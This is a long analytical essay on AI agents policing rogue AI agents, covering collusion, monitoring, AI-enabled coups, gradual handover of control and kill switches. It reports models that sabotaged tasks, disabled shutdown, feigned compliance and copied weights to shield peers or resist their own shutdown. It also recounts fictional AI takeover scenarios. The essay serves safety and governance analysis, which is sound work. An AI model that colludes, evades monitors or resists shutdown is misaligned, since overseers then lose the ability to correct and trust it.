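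Two cases in Human Progress raise concerns about AI police. Breeders made most dogs gentle, but they selected pit bulls and rottweilers for aggression against other animals. The essay also describes "Robotic Park", computer scientist Pedro Domingos's idea of having robots fight for control of a factory and letting the winners reproduce, and calls it a very bad idea. If AI police constantly fought rogue agents and developers copied whichever police did best, the process would partly resemble both cases. The main difference from Robotic Park is that people would still choose which police agents to copy.

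Hendrycks replies that people can select only against behaviour they can see. He cites the anthropologist Boehm, who observed that human groups have punished aggression for thousands of generations without getting rid of it. People with predatory inclinations often behave well when others might punish them, so they survive and pass those inclinations on.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 candidate police agents, of which 100 would abuse their powers if nobody were watching. The tests catch 90 of these, and the developer discards them. Only 10 of the remaining 910 are dangerous, so the selection has cut the dangerous share from 10% to about 1%. But those 10 are the dangerous agents that were best at passing the tests. If the developer bases the next generation on any of them, the same tests may catch fewer than nine in ten of its dangerous agents.

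Heylighen and Human Progress give good reasons to expect that most police AIs won't want power. That would make a general conspiracy less likely, but police AIs would still need checks, because an agent that oversteps its warrant to finish a task can do serious harm even if it doesn't want power.

### Collusion and mutual dependence

Hendrycks's AI Leviathan depends on AIs being able to cooperate. He warns that helping them cooperate would be catastrophic if they colluded against people. A Leviathan lowers the risk from any single agent but creates a risk that the whole group fails at once. He thinks it plausible that a group of AIs with different goals would still be less dangerous than one very powerful AI.

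Police agents and rogue agents could end up colluding without planning to. They might run on copies of the same model and be inclined to help each other, as the agents in the July attack were. They might also come to depend on each other without communicating. If a police force received computing power for every copy it removed, it would get more in the long run by leaving a few copies to spread than by removing them all.

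Investigators could test whether AI police spare rogue agents built on their own model by planting harmless copies of known rogue agents and checking which ones the police report. If the police find 95% of the copies made with another model but only 60% of those made with their own, investigators would need to find out why. But police agents that could recognise a planted copy might report it and still spare the real rogue agents.

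Hendrycks proposes preventing collusion by making humans and AIs depend on each other. He compares this to coral and algae, each of which would do worse if it harmed the other. The coral shelters the algae and supplies compounds they need for photosynthesis, while the algae produce oxygen, help remove the coral's waste and pass on as much as 90% of the organic material they make.

Advanced AIs would naturally need little from people, so developers would have to make them depend on people. Hendrycks suggests designing AIs so that they could not work properly, or could not spread, unless people were doing well. But he expects selection to favor AIs that escape this requirement, because AIs could do most things more efficiently without people.

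If police agents without the built-in dependence perform even slightly better, they could become the majority without anyone deciding to end the dependence. Suppose they start as 1% of the force and remove rogue copies 10% more effectively than the others. If operators copy agents in proportion to their results, the independent agents will make up about 54% of the force after 50 rounds of copying.

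The operators could prevent this by refusing to copy the independent version. Refusing would be hard for a government whose police were losing, or whose rivals had already dropped the requirement. Hendrycks thinks the artificial dependence could still help in the short term, while people work out what relationship with AI they want.

### Brin's rival AIs

David Brin, a science-fiction writer trained as a physicist, would rely on rivalry between AIs instead. In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, he argues that competition is the only thing that has ever restrained powerful people, as when lawyers challenge other lawyers and companies challenge other companies. He expects that soon only AIs will be quick enough to catch other AIs cheating, so he wants people to reward them for informing on one another. Brin (2026) makes the same case and dismisses kill switches, state regulation and attempts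 to teach AIs ethical values.

For this to work, AIs would have to be separate individuals of roughly equal strength. Brin wants each to have a registered name and a "soul kernel", a small part of the program kept in a specific piece of hardware. The rest of the AI could run anywhere, but anyone dealing with it could query the kernel to check its identity. A less capable AI would need a registered one to vouch for it. Businesses and other AIs would refuse to deal with any AI that failed the check.

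Ball's identity scheme, described earlier, would help authorities punish an agent once they knew what it had done. Brin's scheme would also give other AIs a reason to look for wrongdoing. An AI whose report on a misbehaving peer helped stop the harm would get more memory, processing power or access to physical resources. Unlike regulation, Brin argues, this would not require people to define every kind of misbehaviour in advance. He thinks the rivalry could keep working even after AIs became too clever for people to follow, because the AIs doing the watching would improve too.

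Competition authorities already use a similar method against companies that secretly agree to fix prices. The first company to confess can escape punishment, so each has to worry that another will confess first. This is encouraging for Brin, because companies in a cartel sometimes report one another even though they share an interest in silence.

But the method depends on each member being unsure what the others will do. Suppose 20 AIs know about a scheme and each has a 10% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 stay silent is about 12% (0.9²⁰). If they are copies of one model and always decide alike, the chance is 90%. Giving the copies separate names and hardware would not make their decisions more independent.

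Shared interests can also outweigh the reward for reporting. If an AI would get 100 hours of extra computing for reporting a joint scheme, but five hours a week for keeping quiet about it, it gains more by staying silent if the scheme lasts more than 20 weeks. Silence is risky because someone else might report the scheme first, but an AI surrounded by its own copies has less reason to fear that.

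Rewards would also encourage false reports. An AI could plant evidence on a rival or provoke it into misbehaving, so somebody would have to judge the accusations. Brin declines to design the courts. With human judges, the scheme would work only for misconduct that people can understand. Using AI judges instead would mean worrying about their loyalty too.

This weakens Brin's claim that rivalry could continue after people had lost the ability to keep up. It is less of a problem for ordinary police work, because checking a report is often much easier than discovering what it describes. A person might never find a rogue copy hidden among 10,000 servers, but could confirm it was there once another AI pointed to it. Brin does not know whether his proposal would work, though he thinks nothing else could.

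### Whether models report or shield one another

Experiments so far suggest that AI models won't necessarily act as rivals. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, tested whether models would protect other models from shutdown. Researchers gave a model a task and told it about its past interactions with another AI, but did not tell it to protect that AI. Toback (2026), in *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That*, describes one scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, instructed Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server, which would have shut down the other AI.

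All eight models in the study sometimes misbehaved to protect the other AI. They introduced errors on purpose, disabled shutdown processes, pretended to comply or tried to copy the other AI's weights elsewhere. In some conditions, they did this up to 99% of the time. They were more protective of an AI that had cooperated with them, but also protected ones they recognised as uncooperative. Models were also more likely to resist their own shutdown when another AI was present.

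This is a serious result for AI police, whose job would be to shut down other AIs. The models came from six developers in the United States and China, so hiring police agents from several companies might not create rivals. The result also counts against Heylighen's view that language models have no tendency towards self-preservation, although a model could resist shutdown without a drive to survive.

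The researchers are unsure why it happens. According to Fortune (2026), they suggest that models may have picked up human patterns of protecting loved ones and even strangers, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents, or something resembling "AI solidarity". The explanation matters because a police AI that avoids harming other agents in general might act once it understood how many people a rogue agent was hurting, while the same information might make little difference to one that tends to side with other AIs against people.

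These situations were simulated, and the models had not been trained for police work. An uncooperative AI also differs from one that is robbing people. Police training might reduce the tendency to shield others, but developers would need to show that it worked against agents that asked for help or offered something in return.

The July attack provides some real-world evidence. *Who Guards The Guards* (Madgula, 2026) reports that investigators searched the transcripts for any agent that had considered alerting a human. They found fewer than 10 instances, and the agents decided against it every time. These agents shared a developer and an interest in beating the test, and nobody had offered them a reward for reporting. Brin's scheme would add a reward but would not change the shared training.

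Models can be much more forthcoming when asked. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, asking Claude to report whether the user may have made a harmful request, what kind of harm it involved and how urgently a person should review the conversation. Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

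Since June 2026, a model's reports on its own work have uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. It is encouraging that a model will do this, but the reports are mainly about what users asked for. A model that readily reports a user might still protect another AI.

False alarms would also need attention. Suppose police agents assessed a million of their own actions, of which 1,000 were improper. With the same detection and false-positive rates, they would correctly flag 780 and wrongly flag about 10,000, so only about 7% of the flagged actions would be improper. Ranking reports by urgency and asking a different model about the same actions would both help human reviewers. Police forces could start routinely asking agents about their actions now, since this costs far less than Brin's system of registered rivals.

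### Police who obey a few people

AI police could be well aligned with the people in charge, refuse every offer from rogue agents and still be dangerous to everyone else. LeCun's distinction between policing AI systems and policing people becomes less clear as people rely more on agents for their payments, messages and work. Whoever controlled the AI police could freeze an opponent's money, cut off a newspaper's agents or search a political party's computers, and describe each action as a defence against rogue AI. The technical evidence might be secret, or too complicated for outsiders to dispute.

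Leaders who want to seize or abuse power now need many people to help them, and some may refuse. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet Union tried to seize power, but members of an elite security unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building. The coup collapsed within three days. Officers can also delay, warn the target or talk to a journalist. A leader therefore has to consider what thousands of people will tolerate.

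An AI police force could replace human officers with copies of a single model. If one copy would obey an illegal order, all of them probably would. A leader might need the cooperation of only the few people who could change the model's training or give it instructions.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, describes three ways people could use AI to seize power. Leaders could openly replace officials and soldiers with AIs loyal to them personally. A developer could secretly train a loyalty into a model that many institutions then use. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan and carry out a takeover.

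The need to stop rogue agents could make any of these easier to justify or hide. A leader might cite a spreading rogue agent as the reason to ask for AIs that obey without delay. A company that supplied police agents to several governments could give them all the same hidden loyalty. Officials might give only a few people access to the strongest defensive AI, to keep it from criminals.

An independent reviewer who could read the orders might spot open favouritism. Finding a hidden loyalty would be harder, because the AI police might behave perfectly until they had reason to act on it. Investigators would have to examine how the developer had trained the model, as well as how it behaved. Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing models for secret loyalties, training them to refuse to help with coups, and sharing access to powerful AI among several institutions.

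Hendrycks worries that after a successful takeover, a regime could write its own values into its AI, use the AI to watch the public, and make it nearly impossible to restore the values that most people want. He suggests that AIs could consult a simulated "moral parliament", whose delegates represent different moral views and bargain over what to do. This might keep an AI from taking one faction's ideas to an extreme, but anyone able to retrain the AI could remove the parliament.

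A misaligned police AI that resisted correction would be very dangerous, but the people with authority to correct it might be the ones planning a coup. A fully corrigible force, which always accepts correction, would help them, while a force that fought back whenever it suspected a coup would be deciding for itself who should govern.

One compromise is to let police AIs refuse an order but never resist being shut down. If a minister told them to search the computers of every opposition candidate, they could decline and send the order to a court. The minister could switch them off, but would then have no police force to carry out the search. This provides nearly as much protection as a disobedient officer does, without letting the AIs act against the minister.

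The minister might still have the AI retrained until it stopped refusing. To prevent that, changes to the model could require approval from several bodies the minister did not control, such as a court, the legislature and an independent technical agency. The same rule would slow urgent repairs, so the bodies would need to agree in advance which repairs could go ahead without their approval.

Human officers are not always a good check either, since many have carried out illegal orders. A well-trained AI might refuse more consistently than frightened or ambitious people. But it could also mistake a lawful order for a coup, especially if it was prone to the motivated reasoning that Anthropic found in its models. If the AI could only refuse orders and report them, such a mistake would do less harm, although a refusal could still be dangerous if the number of rogue agents was doubling every hour.

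## How the need for protection could lead people to hand over control

People could lose control of an AI police force even if nobody seizes it. They could give it more authority gradually, with a good reason for each step, until they could no longer do without it or tell what it was doing. This would be voluntary disempowerment, in which people lose control over important decisions through their own choices. It could happen even if the police agents were loyal and the officials honest, though disloyal agents would make it far more dangerous.

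### From advice to dependence

The path has six steps:

1. AI advises human defenders.
2. AI acts once a person approves.
3. Approval becomes too slow.
4. AI gains standing authority to act without asking.
5. AI gains wider surveillance and physical means, such as drones.
6. People can no longer judge its reports.

Imagine a national agency that defends hospitals and power companies against rogue agents. At first its AI recommends which machines to isolate, and people isolate them. This goes well, so the agency lets the AI isolate machines itself once an officer approves. Ten officers handle 200 requests in an eight-hour day, which gives them 24 minutes for each. Then attacks increase, the AI sends 2,000 requests a day, and the officers have less than two and a half minutes for each. One night a request to isolate a hospital server waits four hours in the queue, and a rogue agent wipes the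 patient records. An inquiry finds that the request was correct but the officers didn't review it in time.

The agency now lets the AI isolate machines on its own, and officers review its decisions afterwards. The rogue agents move to private networks that the AI can't see, so the legislature lets it monitor those too. Some agents pay people to run chips in rented warehouses, so the agency gives the AI drones and remote control of electricity switches. By now the AI has rewritten most of its own detection methods. One month it reports 4,000 removals, down from 40,000 the month before. The agency's director can't tell whether the threat has shrunk, the rogue agents have learned to hide, or the AI has stopped looking. She asks a second AI, which agrees with the first, but she can't check that one either.

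Each decision solved a real problem, and any official who had refused would have had to answer for the next hospital.

The human checks would probably lapse for the sake of efficiency. Hendrycks expects overseers to examine an AI's work carefully at first, then stop after months or years of finding nothing to correct. But a clean record is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. Suppose the officers approved 50,000 requests in the first year and found no serious mistakes. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 50,000, which at 2,000 requests a day would mean about 44 serious mistakes a year. The rule also assumes that future requests will resemble past ones, which would be false if rogue agents were trying to fool the AI, or if the AI behaved differently once it no longer needed approval.

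### What security teams delegate now

Companies already make smaller versions of these choices in their security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks. These teams get far more alerts than they can read. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports a survey by the company Dropzone AI in which 55% of alerts were never investigated and 2% of organisations said they fully investigated every one. The Russian trade article *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга* (Antipov, 2026) cites a poll of 1,450 security workers by another company, Vectra AI. Their organisations received an average of nearly 3,000 alerts a day and left 63% of them unhandled.

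Both companies sell AI for this work, and Antipov points out that Vectra's numbers come from people's answers, not system logs. Still, the two surveys roughly agree. Without an AI investigator, many alerts would not be investigated at all, so the early steps are easy to defend.

Most security teams still require human approval before AI acts. In Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), another vendor's survey, 70% of security professionals said that AI in their centre could act with human approval, 13% said that it could only recommend actions, and 14% said that it could take some remedial action independently. Chief information security officers were more likely to report independent action (18%) than the threat analysts who work with the tools (9%). Darktrace suspects that executives overestimate how much their organisations have automated, which would mean that some leaders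 do not know how much authority their AI has.

A person with formal authority can also approve an action without really judging it. The training organisation SANS (2026) found that 79% of security centres use AI tools, but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. It considers an analyst who trusts the AI too readily a bigger risk than a bad tool. According to Antipov, analysts who saw an AI label an event as safe missed three times as many attacks as analysts who worked without the label. If that figure holds up, human approval may add much less protection than people would expect from the formal chain of authority.

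Some people in the industry want AI to rely less on human approval. Aubley (2026), in *Autonomous AI Defense*, calls for taking AI "off the leash" so that it can find and fix threats at machine speed. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has published the argument that relying on human confirmation recreates the backlogs that AI was meant to clear. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) makes a related point about companies that will soon run thousands of agents.

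The 2026 war on Iran raised the same issue with lives at stake. Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled military system, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports, citing US officials, that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. In Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

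A pace of a thousand targets in a day doesn't by itself show that approval had become a formality. That is one target every 86 seconds, but 50 officers working in parallel could have spent more than an hour on each. The number of proposed targets that officers rejected would be better evidence.

The evidence is much better for the early steps than for the late ones:

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
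| AI advises | Common. Only 2% in Darktrace's survey gave AI no role in decisions. |
| AI acts with approval | Common. 70% in the same survey. |
| Approval becomes too slow | Partly observed. Security teams have large backlogs, but nobody has shown that approval is what usually delays them. |
| AI gains standing authority | Observed on a small scale. 14% allow some independent action in their security centres. |
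| AI gains wider surveillance and physical means | Conjecture for AI police. Militaries already use AI in targeting. |
| People can't judge its reports | Mostly conjecture, with early signs. |

METR relied on one of the models involved in the July 2026 attack to analyse it, which is an early sign of this kind of dependence. But METR's investigators could still read any transcript they chose, whereas the director of the invented agency could not have understood her AI's records.

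### The dependence loop

Backlogs explain why people start to delegate to AI, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a loop that could lead them to delegate more. A company first uses AI for emails and administration, then for complex projects, whole departments and supply chains. The work becomes too fast and complicated for any person to manage, so only more AI can keep up with it. Competitors have to follow or lose business, and attempts to maintain human oversight mainly confirm that people are too slow. People give up authority through small decisions that each save time or money, without ever deciding to surrender it.

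They expect the same in defence, where a country that removed AI from its forces would be outmatched by one that did not. The loop may be tighter for AI police than for a business, because the rogue agents that survive each sweep are the hardest to catch, so the government then needs more capable police.

This argument rests on incentives rather than measurement, and the loop has a weak point because faster rogue agents do not always require faster defenders. If cloud companies made every new customer wait a day before renting a thousand chips, a rogue agent could not get them sooner by thinking faster. The loop is strongest where defenders have no way to slow rogue agents down.

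Although Hendrycks and colleagues describe this trap, they still recommend that states adopt AI-enabled weapons and carefully integrate AI into military command, because they think military strength increasingly depends on both. They also list keeping meaningful human control over such systems among the problems that technical fixes alone won't solve.

The newsletter Planned Obsolescence, by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, similarly argues that people will need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Developers already rely on AI to find and patch software flaws fast enough. Auditors may need it to spot subtle fraud, and readers may need it to filter propaganda. If drones could hunt down anyone anywhere, governments might need AI surveillance and drone police to prevent murders. Eventually every country's military would depend wholly on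 AI to defend against other countries' AI.

The comparison with cars is limited because a police car has no goals and any of several manufacturers can supply one. Cotra worries about both differences. Developers are likely to train their AIs in broadly similar ways, so the systems running rival militaries might share faults and even cooperate against both governments. One company might also get so far ahead that no other AI could defend against its own, and people would have to rely "entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude."

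That last outcome requires AI to greatly speed up AI research, because the leading companies are only a few months apart. If AI made research ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Without such a speed-up, governments could probably keep buying protection from several suppliers, but this would not help if they all had the same fault.

### Why rivals make one another less safe

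Hendrycks gives an example from war in which leaders believe that giving AI more control over their weapons carries a 10% chance of losing control of the AI, but that refusing carries a 99% chance of defeat. They may well accept the 10% risk. If delegating would prevent defeat, refusing makes sense only if they consider loss of control at least about ten times as bad as losing the war, and people fighting for survival may see little difference between the two.

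But the enemy can reason in the same way. The table is based on two equally matched countries and a loss of control that would harm both, whoever caused it.

| | B keeps people in charge | B delegates to AI |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps people in charge | Even odds of winning; no risk of losing control | A almost certainly loses; 10% risk |
| A delegates to AI | B almost certainly loses; 10% risk | Even odds of winning; 19% risk |

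Whatever B does, A greatly improves its chance of winning by delegating. If B has delegated, A adds only nine percentage points of risk by doing the same, because A already bears the risk B created. So both delegate, and they end up with the same odds of winning as before, plus a 19% chance of catastrophe (1 − 0.9²). With five such countries, the chance would be 41%.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to global Russian roulette. They contrast it with the Manhattan Project, where some scientists feared the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of this at three in a million. The 19% in the table is more than 60,000 times his limit.

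The example depends heavily on its 99% figure. If delegating raised a country's chance of winning only from 45% to 55%, a 10% risk of losing control of its weapons would clearly not be worth taking. Real leaders seldom know such numbers, and late in the process of handing over control, they might get them from the same AI that was asking for more authority.

Two countries that understood the table would want to agree to keep people in charge, and each would need to check that the other was complying. Inspectors can count missiles, but it is much harder to confirm that an officer really decides when to fire them, because a government could change the software within minutes after the inspectors left.

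### Christiano's story of protection that works

Nobody has observed the last steps toward handing over control, so writers have explored them in fiction. In a 2021 story by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, people hand over control mostly by taking sensible precautions.

AIs run factories, invest money and design weapons. People soon can't follow the details, so they judge by results. Savings grow, and simulated wars end with the cities safe. Sometimes the results are fake, as when a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. People respond by adding sensors, auditing the auditors and penalising AIs for any deception discovered later.

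Then drones become able to steal, kidnap and extort without anyone tracing them to an owner, so every city needs automated defences. New rules and many cameras eventually make the attacks traceable again. People do not understand how the rules or the surveillance work, but they can see that they are safe. They could still stop the machines to find out what is going on, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant.

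The AIs have learned to make sure that no problem ever shows up in a report. For years, the best way to do that is to prevent problems, but eventually it is to take over the sensors. The machines stop or kill anyone who tries to interfere.

Christiano did not present this story as his forecast. He wrote that, compared with what he expected, alignment was somewhat harder in the story, society more competent and the outcome worse. He placed the story at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these counts, but those figures are not odds for the story as a whole. He expected people to have more time to solve such problems and to make more progress on them. He also doubted that society would be so well organised, and thought an earlier and messier breakdown quite likely.

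A reader asked why some inspector AI would not expose the plot for a reward, much as Brin proposes. Christiano answered that people would have to be unable to understand the evidence even when an AI pointed it out, and acknowledged this was one of the more pessimistic parts of the story.

Ordinary police work is some way from that condition. If a police agent reports a rogue copy on a server, a person can inspect the server. But protection also depends on reports that nothing is there, and these are much harder to check. Antipov makes the same point about today's security centres, where an AI investigator may find no sign of an attack because a network log never arrived. In Christiano's story, people rely almost entirely on reports that nothing is wrong.

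### The treaty in AI 2027

The AIs in Christiano's story try to make the reports look good. In AI 2027, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, the AIs try to gain power, and their best argument for giving it to them is that people need protection.

In the fictional scenario AI 2027, an American company called OpenBrain uses an AI called Agent-4 for both research and cybersecurity. Agent-4 is a natural choice for the security work because it is skilled at hacking and the company is at risk of Chinese theft. Safety researchers then find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, and they want to return to a weaker model. But a Chinese company is only two months behind, and a committee votes six to four to keep using Agent-4. According to the scenario's summary, the people making the decision would also lose a lot of power if they slowed the research down.

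Agent-4 builds a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to it. Agent-5 convinces the US military that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons, and promises weapons that can resist them. Senior officers put aside their discomfort about removing humans from the loop. Chinese AIs are making the same argument in Beijing, so each country's AI helps create the threat that makes the other's indispensable.

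The arms race ends with a treaty that the AIs propose. Under it, both countries will replace their systems with a new one, Consensus-1, which is supposed to help both nations flourish. The two AIs design it together, and international monitors watch the old chips go out of service. But Consensus-1 is a compromise between two misaligned AIs that chose to share power instead of fighting. It pursues the aims of both, and no rival AI is left to expose it. People grow more confident with every peaceful week, until Consensus-1 kills almost everyone in 2030.

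The AI Futures Project's follow-up, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), describes something closer to a protection racket. This time the US government shuts Agent-4 down, but only after it has escaped. Agent-4 helps criminal gangs and terrorists because desperate governments will then give it more power. Some governments bring it into their cyberdefence and policing, and crime falls sharply. Others let it control the targeting of drones and missiles. Here too the crisis ends with an arms-control treaty and a Consensus-1 that enforces it and runs on most of the world's AI chips. People survive, but Consensus-1 also enforces a secret deal that gives three-quarters of space to the two misaligned AIs.

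The forecasters hedge all this heavily. AI 2027 compares guessing the strategy of an AI more capable than people to predicting the moves of a much better chess player, and the forecasters say they are not particularly attached to its version of events. One member of the AI Futures Project thought the follow-up's sudden crisis and grand treaty were a bit too fast and optimistic, though similar things often happen in the group's crisis exercises.

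The 2025 scenario is weakest as a test of this path where officials accept an AI's account of the enemy's weapons, because governments have their own satellites, spies and inspectors. These sources do not always prevent mistakes. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that inspectors had failed to find, and no AI had misled it. But outsiders could use separate evidence to dispute the claim that Iraq had such weapons, and they could dispute Agent-5's claims in the same way unless AIs also processed all of that evidence.

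The treaty is harder to dismiss. A single AI that enforces arms control would solve the problem of trust between the two countries, so both might sincerely accept it. It would also end the rivalry that gave each a reason to look for faults in the other's system.

### States that need their citizens less

Neither of these takeovers is necessary for people to lose control, according to Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Their argument is about what makes governments serve people in the first place. Elections matter, but so does the fact that states need their citizens, and AI could remove that need in three areas:

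- Taxes: governments invest in education and prosperity partly because people's work pays for the state. If AI did most of the work, the revenue would come from AI profits.
- Security: a government cannot badly mistreat the people from whom it draws its soldiers and police, and those people can refuse orders. AI forces would weaken both restraints.
- Law: human officials and judges use discretion when they apply rules. AI could take over much of this work and make the law too complex for ordinary people to use.

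Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to rentier states, which get their income from oil or similar sources. These states depend less on taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army, so they have less reason to listen to anyone else.

AI police would affect security most directly. They would replace human officers, who might refuse orders, and the surveillance used to find rogue agents might also let the government predict and prevent protests. People could lose control without anyone plotting to take it. Crime might fall and services might improve, while people kept voting for politicians who relied on AI to write and explain the laws. Oversight boards might survive, but they would need more AI to understand what they were overseeing.

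The evidence from oil states supports this only in part. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it remained one. This suggests that good institutions can outlast the conditions that helped create them, at least for some decades. But even the richest oil state still needs human police and soldiers, as every government so far has, so no historical case tests the full argument. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point when they write that the restraint is easy to overlook because nobody has seen it absent.

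*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If mass unemployment, unrest or a string of AI failures interrupted that progress, governments might go on needing people for much longer. But an interruption would not necessarily favour human control, because a government facing unrest might want AI police even more.

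### When institutions refuse

Every version of the path assumes that people keep agreeing to hand over control, and in practice they often don't. Darktrace found that 74% of security professionals were deliberately limiting what AI could do in their centres until its explanations improved. In a poll of just over a hundred professionals by the security company Cyware, 77% wanted AI security tools to work under human oversight (Knowles, 2026, *Security teams want AI tools under human oversight*). *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) offers a method for granting authority one kind of action at a time, with a named person accountable for each grant and an expiry date.

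One reason for the caution is that an overactive defender's mistakes are expensive and easy to see. Antipov warns that an automated defence could stop a company's sales or cut it off from its backups at the worst moment. A manager who has seen this happen will probably take back the system's authority, however well it performs on average.

Governments have also limited automation, both their own and that of others. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, automated trading helped to wipe out about a trillion dollars of share value within minutes. The market soon recovered, but American regulators introduced automatic pauses in the trading of individual shares whose prices moved too far too fast. The pauses applied to all traders, who had competed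 for years to be faster than one another.

These cases are evidence against the idea that competition always overcomes caution. How strong that evidence is depends on whether the refusals would survive a worse threat, and many of them are conditional. The security teams in Darktrace's survey are waiting for better explanations, while Zeltser's method and the argument from the Cloud Security Alliance both let an AI's autonomy grow as it earns trust. This kind of caution could be the start of lasting limits, or it could only slow the handover of control. In RAND's exercise, officials leaned towards more aggressive action when they feared further attacks, which gives some reason to expect that an emergency would speed up the handover.

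The trading pauses lasted partly because a single authority could impose them on every competitor. No authority can impose limits on rival militaries in this way, and the Biden–Xi agreement did not include inspections. Policing within one country is more like the stock market, because a government could require every police agent to get human approval before entering a private home's network or using a drone, and no police force would fall behind another by obeying. But rogue agents would not have to wait for approval, so officials would have to keep persuading the public that the delays did less harm than the mistakes they prevented.

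## Whether the handover could be reversed

Handing too much authority to AI police would be a much smaller mistake if people could take it back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines humanity as permanently disempowered only if people have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and will never again have a realistic way to restore it. People could be numerous, healthy and rich and still meet this definition. But heavy dependence on AI does not meet it, and neither does a loss of control that people later reverse.

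To have meaningful influence, people need to be able to change the AI's objectives, dispute its decisions and revise the whole arrangement through their institutions, but they don't need to supervise every action.

Nobody can observe that a loss of control is permanent, because people who had failed to regain control for 30 years might still succeed in the 31st. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore expect anyone who claims that a loss is permanent to explain what rules out recovery. They also distinguish people's current influence from their chance of keeping or regaining it. Suppose one country lets AI run nearly all its cyberdefence but practises every month without it, while another has an official sign every order but could not last a day without the AI. People in the first country have less influence today but a better chance of keeping or regaining it.

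### Five tests of reversibility

People can take back the authority of AI police in practice only if they pass all five of these tests:

1. They can tell that something is wrong.
2. They can agree to act.
3. They can switch the system off.
4. They can survive without it.
5. They meet no effective resistance.

The director of the invented agency, whose AI suddenly reported far fewer removals, has the legal right to shut the AI down. But she fails the first test because she can't tell whether anything is wrong, and without evidence she will struggle to persuade anyone else.

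If a country had an 80% chance of passing each test, and the chances were independent, it would pass all five only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 33%). But one cause can make a country fail several tests. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) considers whether a superintelligent AI could hold limited governing authority and still meet six conditions from political theory, such as accountability and reversibility. Rost argues that checks that work separately on human institutions start to fail together when applied to such an AI, because each depends on people understanding what the institution is doing. A central bank's critics, its auditors and the legislature can all understand a decision about interest rates. If nobody could read the logs of an AI police force, officials would miss problems, fail to convince one another and have trouble confirming that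 a shutdown had worked.

Rost has in mind an AI far more capable than any human institution, and AI police need not be that capable. But one of Rost's requirements also suits weaker systems. Identifiable human institutions should hold the power to override the AI, and using that power should not require abilities they lack.

Even specialists find the first test hard. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), Anthropic ran its automated monitoring ten times on a set of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught eight every time and missed 20 every time. Repeating the check helped with the other 12, but more repetitions seem unlikely to catch the attacks it always missed. Anthropic reported these figures for Claude Opus 4.6, so its newer monitors may do better.

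Agreement, the second test, is easier to reach when stopping is the default. OpenAI's responders could have prevented the Hugging Face attack by stopping the test run, and the company changed its rules afterward. Axios reports that responders must now pause suspicious activity unless they identify it as a false alarm within 30 minutes. This shifts the burden of proof from those who want to stop to those who want to continue. OpenAI can accept this rule because a pause only delays an experiment. A pause in AI policing might leave hospitals undefended, so governments would be slower to adopt a similar rule.

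### Kill switches

Switching off a model is easy when it runs on known machines. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the usual argument for an off switch also assumes that people find the danger in time, can reach every part of it, and do no greater harm by stopping it. Most AI police would run in data centres that their operators control, so they should be easier to reach than rogue agents. The exceptions would be agents like Vermeer's hunter/killer AI, which would leave copies of themselves on other people's computers.

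A government could also cancel the agents' authority without touching the hardware. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a "legal kill switch", which invalidates an agent's credentials and every credential derived from them, including those of its helpers. A copy made outside this chain would have no valid credential, so any organisation in the scheme would refuse to deal with it. This would work well on police agents that need credentials to enter a network, but it would do little to stop agents that can break in. The ability to enter machines without permission helps AI police reach rogue agents on hijacked servers, but it also makes the police's authority harder to withdraw.

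Many current AI products give users few options between running them fully and shutting them off. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of how agents fail their users, concludes that people can easily hand over authority but have almost no way to limit it. When an AI design feature at the software company Figma exceeded its remit, for example, the company disabled it for everyone. If officials could only shut AI police off entirely, they would rarely do so, because they would have to give up all protection to correct one abuse. Axios describes a product with finer controls from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account. With similar controls, a legislature could take drones away from AI police but let them keep monitoring networks.

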